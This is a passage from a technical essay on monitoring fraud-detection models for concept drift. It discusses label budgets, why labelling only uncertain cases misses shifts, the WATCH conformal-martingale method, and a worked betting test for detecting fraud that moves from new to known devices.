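| Sine (artificial) | 48%, 80% | 0.6% | 100%, 50% | 0.03% |

These are good results for so few labels, though each dataset contains only two changes. Pham and colleagues write that precision on these three datasets was above 58.9% and recall above 90%. This does not match their own figures for Sine, where about half the alarms were false. They report that their industrial partners accept false alarms because staff can check them quickly.

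Fraud would be harder for this method, which depends on similar cases having the same label. After the evasion, about 1 in 530 payments from known devices is fraudulent, and the features don't distinguish it from the legitimate ones. If the 15 stored labels came from seven new-device payments and eight known-device ones, they would contain 0.25 frauds on average before the evasion and 0.04 after it. Both before and after, the inspector would usually have no examples of fraud and would classify every payment as legitimate.

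The label budget would be ample. At 0.6%, a company with a million payments a month would label 6,000 of them. The audit described earlier would need only half of these, drawn at random from known devices and counted. When fraud is this rare, a company learns more by adding up its labels over a month than by training a model on the latest 15.

### Why uncertain cases are the wrong ones to label

ECHO's result on the Sine dataset shows the danger of requesting labels only for uncertain cases. Each case's label depends on which side of a curve it falls. At the first change, the two classes swap sides while the features stay the same. A classifier that had learned the old labels well would still be confident about almost every case after the swap, but its predictions would be wrong. ECHO found so few low-confidence cases that it requested about five labels in the whole stream, and it detected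 half of the changes.

Labelling uncertain cases is a sensible way to improve a model when the relationship is stable, because labels near the boundary locate it most precisely, but it is a poor way to check whether the relationship still holds. In the device example, payments from known devices have a score of 0.021%, the lowest possible, so a company that labelled only uncertain payments would choose new devices every time. If it used all 3,000 audit labels there, the expected number of frauds among them would fall from 108 to about 12. The company would have very strong evidence that fraud on new devices had dropped, but it couldn't tell where the fraud had gone because it would have no labels from known devices.

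In the formula for estimating the number of frauds, qᵢ is zero for every payment from a known device. Weighting cannot correct this, because frauds that the company has no chance of labeling never enter the sum. The company can still focus on uncertain or high-value payments if it gives every other payment a known, nonzero chance of selection. But a very small chance makes the estimate erratic, because one fraud then counts as thousands.

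### Betting on labelled payments

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) extends the conformal test martingales introduced earlier to try to distinguish a change in P(Y|X) from a harmless change in P(X). These martingales track the imaginary capital from betting that new cases will look different from old ones. Each case's score measures how badly the model's prediction fits the label, so every case the monitor uses needs a label.

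An ordinary monitor of this kind can raise an alarm when P(X) changes harmlessly, so WATCH runs a second monitor that uses only the features. When the second monitor detects a change, WATCH starts to weight the old cases so that their features resemble those of the new cases. If the first monitor still raises an alarm, either P(Y|X) has changed or P(X) has moved too far for the weights to correct. Prinster and colleagues attribute the alarm to concept shift if the second monitor has detected no change, and to extreme covariate shift if it has.

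In a test on medical spending data, P(X) changed without making the predictions less reliable, and only the unweighted monitor raised an unnecessary alarm. On three datasets with a harmful change in P(Y|X), WATCH needed an average of 116 to 190 labelled cases to detect it, while an earlier method that tracks the error rate directly needed 537 to 803. The unweighted monitor was about as fast as WATCH, so the weights prevent false alarms but do not speed up detection. Prinster and colleagues later found that their main theorem needed an extra assumption, but the covariate-shift case in their experiments satisfies it.

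The diagnosis is less reliable for fraud. The evasion barely changes P(X), so the feature monitor would probably not react, and WATCH would correctly attribute any alarm to a change in P(Y|X). But if a phone launch brought in many new devices in the same month, the feature monitor would react, and WATCH would attribute the alarm to covariate shift.

A more basic difficulty is that the first monitor might raise no alarm. A common score is the size of the model's error, |y − s|, where s is the predicted probability of fraud. Frauds have the largest errors both before and after the evasion, because even a payment from a new device has a predicted probability of only 3.6%. Frauds remain 0.2% of payments, so the evasion only changes the order within the top 0.2% of errors. WATCH's bets, which change the capital by at most half for each case, hardly depend on that order.

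A bet designed for the device example does far better. Let the company label payments at random, multiply its capital by nine for each fraud on a known device, divide it by nine for each fraud on a new device, and leave it alone for legitimate payments. Before the evasion the bet is fair, because the expected multiplier is

0.0002 × 9 + 0.0018 / 9 + 0.998 = 1.

The capital passes 100 once there have been three more frauds on known devices than on new ones. If nothing has changed, the probability that this ever happens is about 0.14%. After the evasion, reaching that point takes about 1,900 labelled payments on average, fewer than the audit uses.

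The factor of nine comes from knowing in advance where the fraud will go. A company can split its capital among several guesses, such as a move to known devices, to smaller amounts or to new payees, and only one of them needs to be roughly right. If the fraud moves somewhere none of the bets cover, the capital may not grow no matter how many labels the company collects. A weighted count of the same random labels would still show that the model was missing more fraud.
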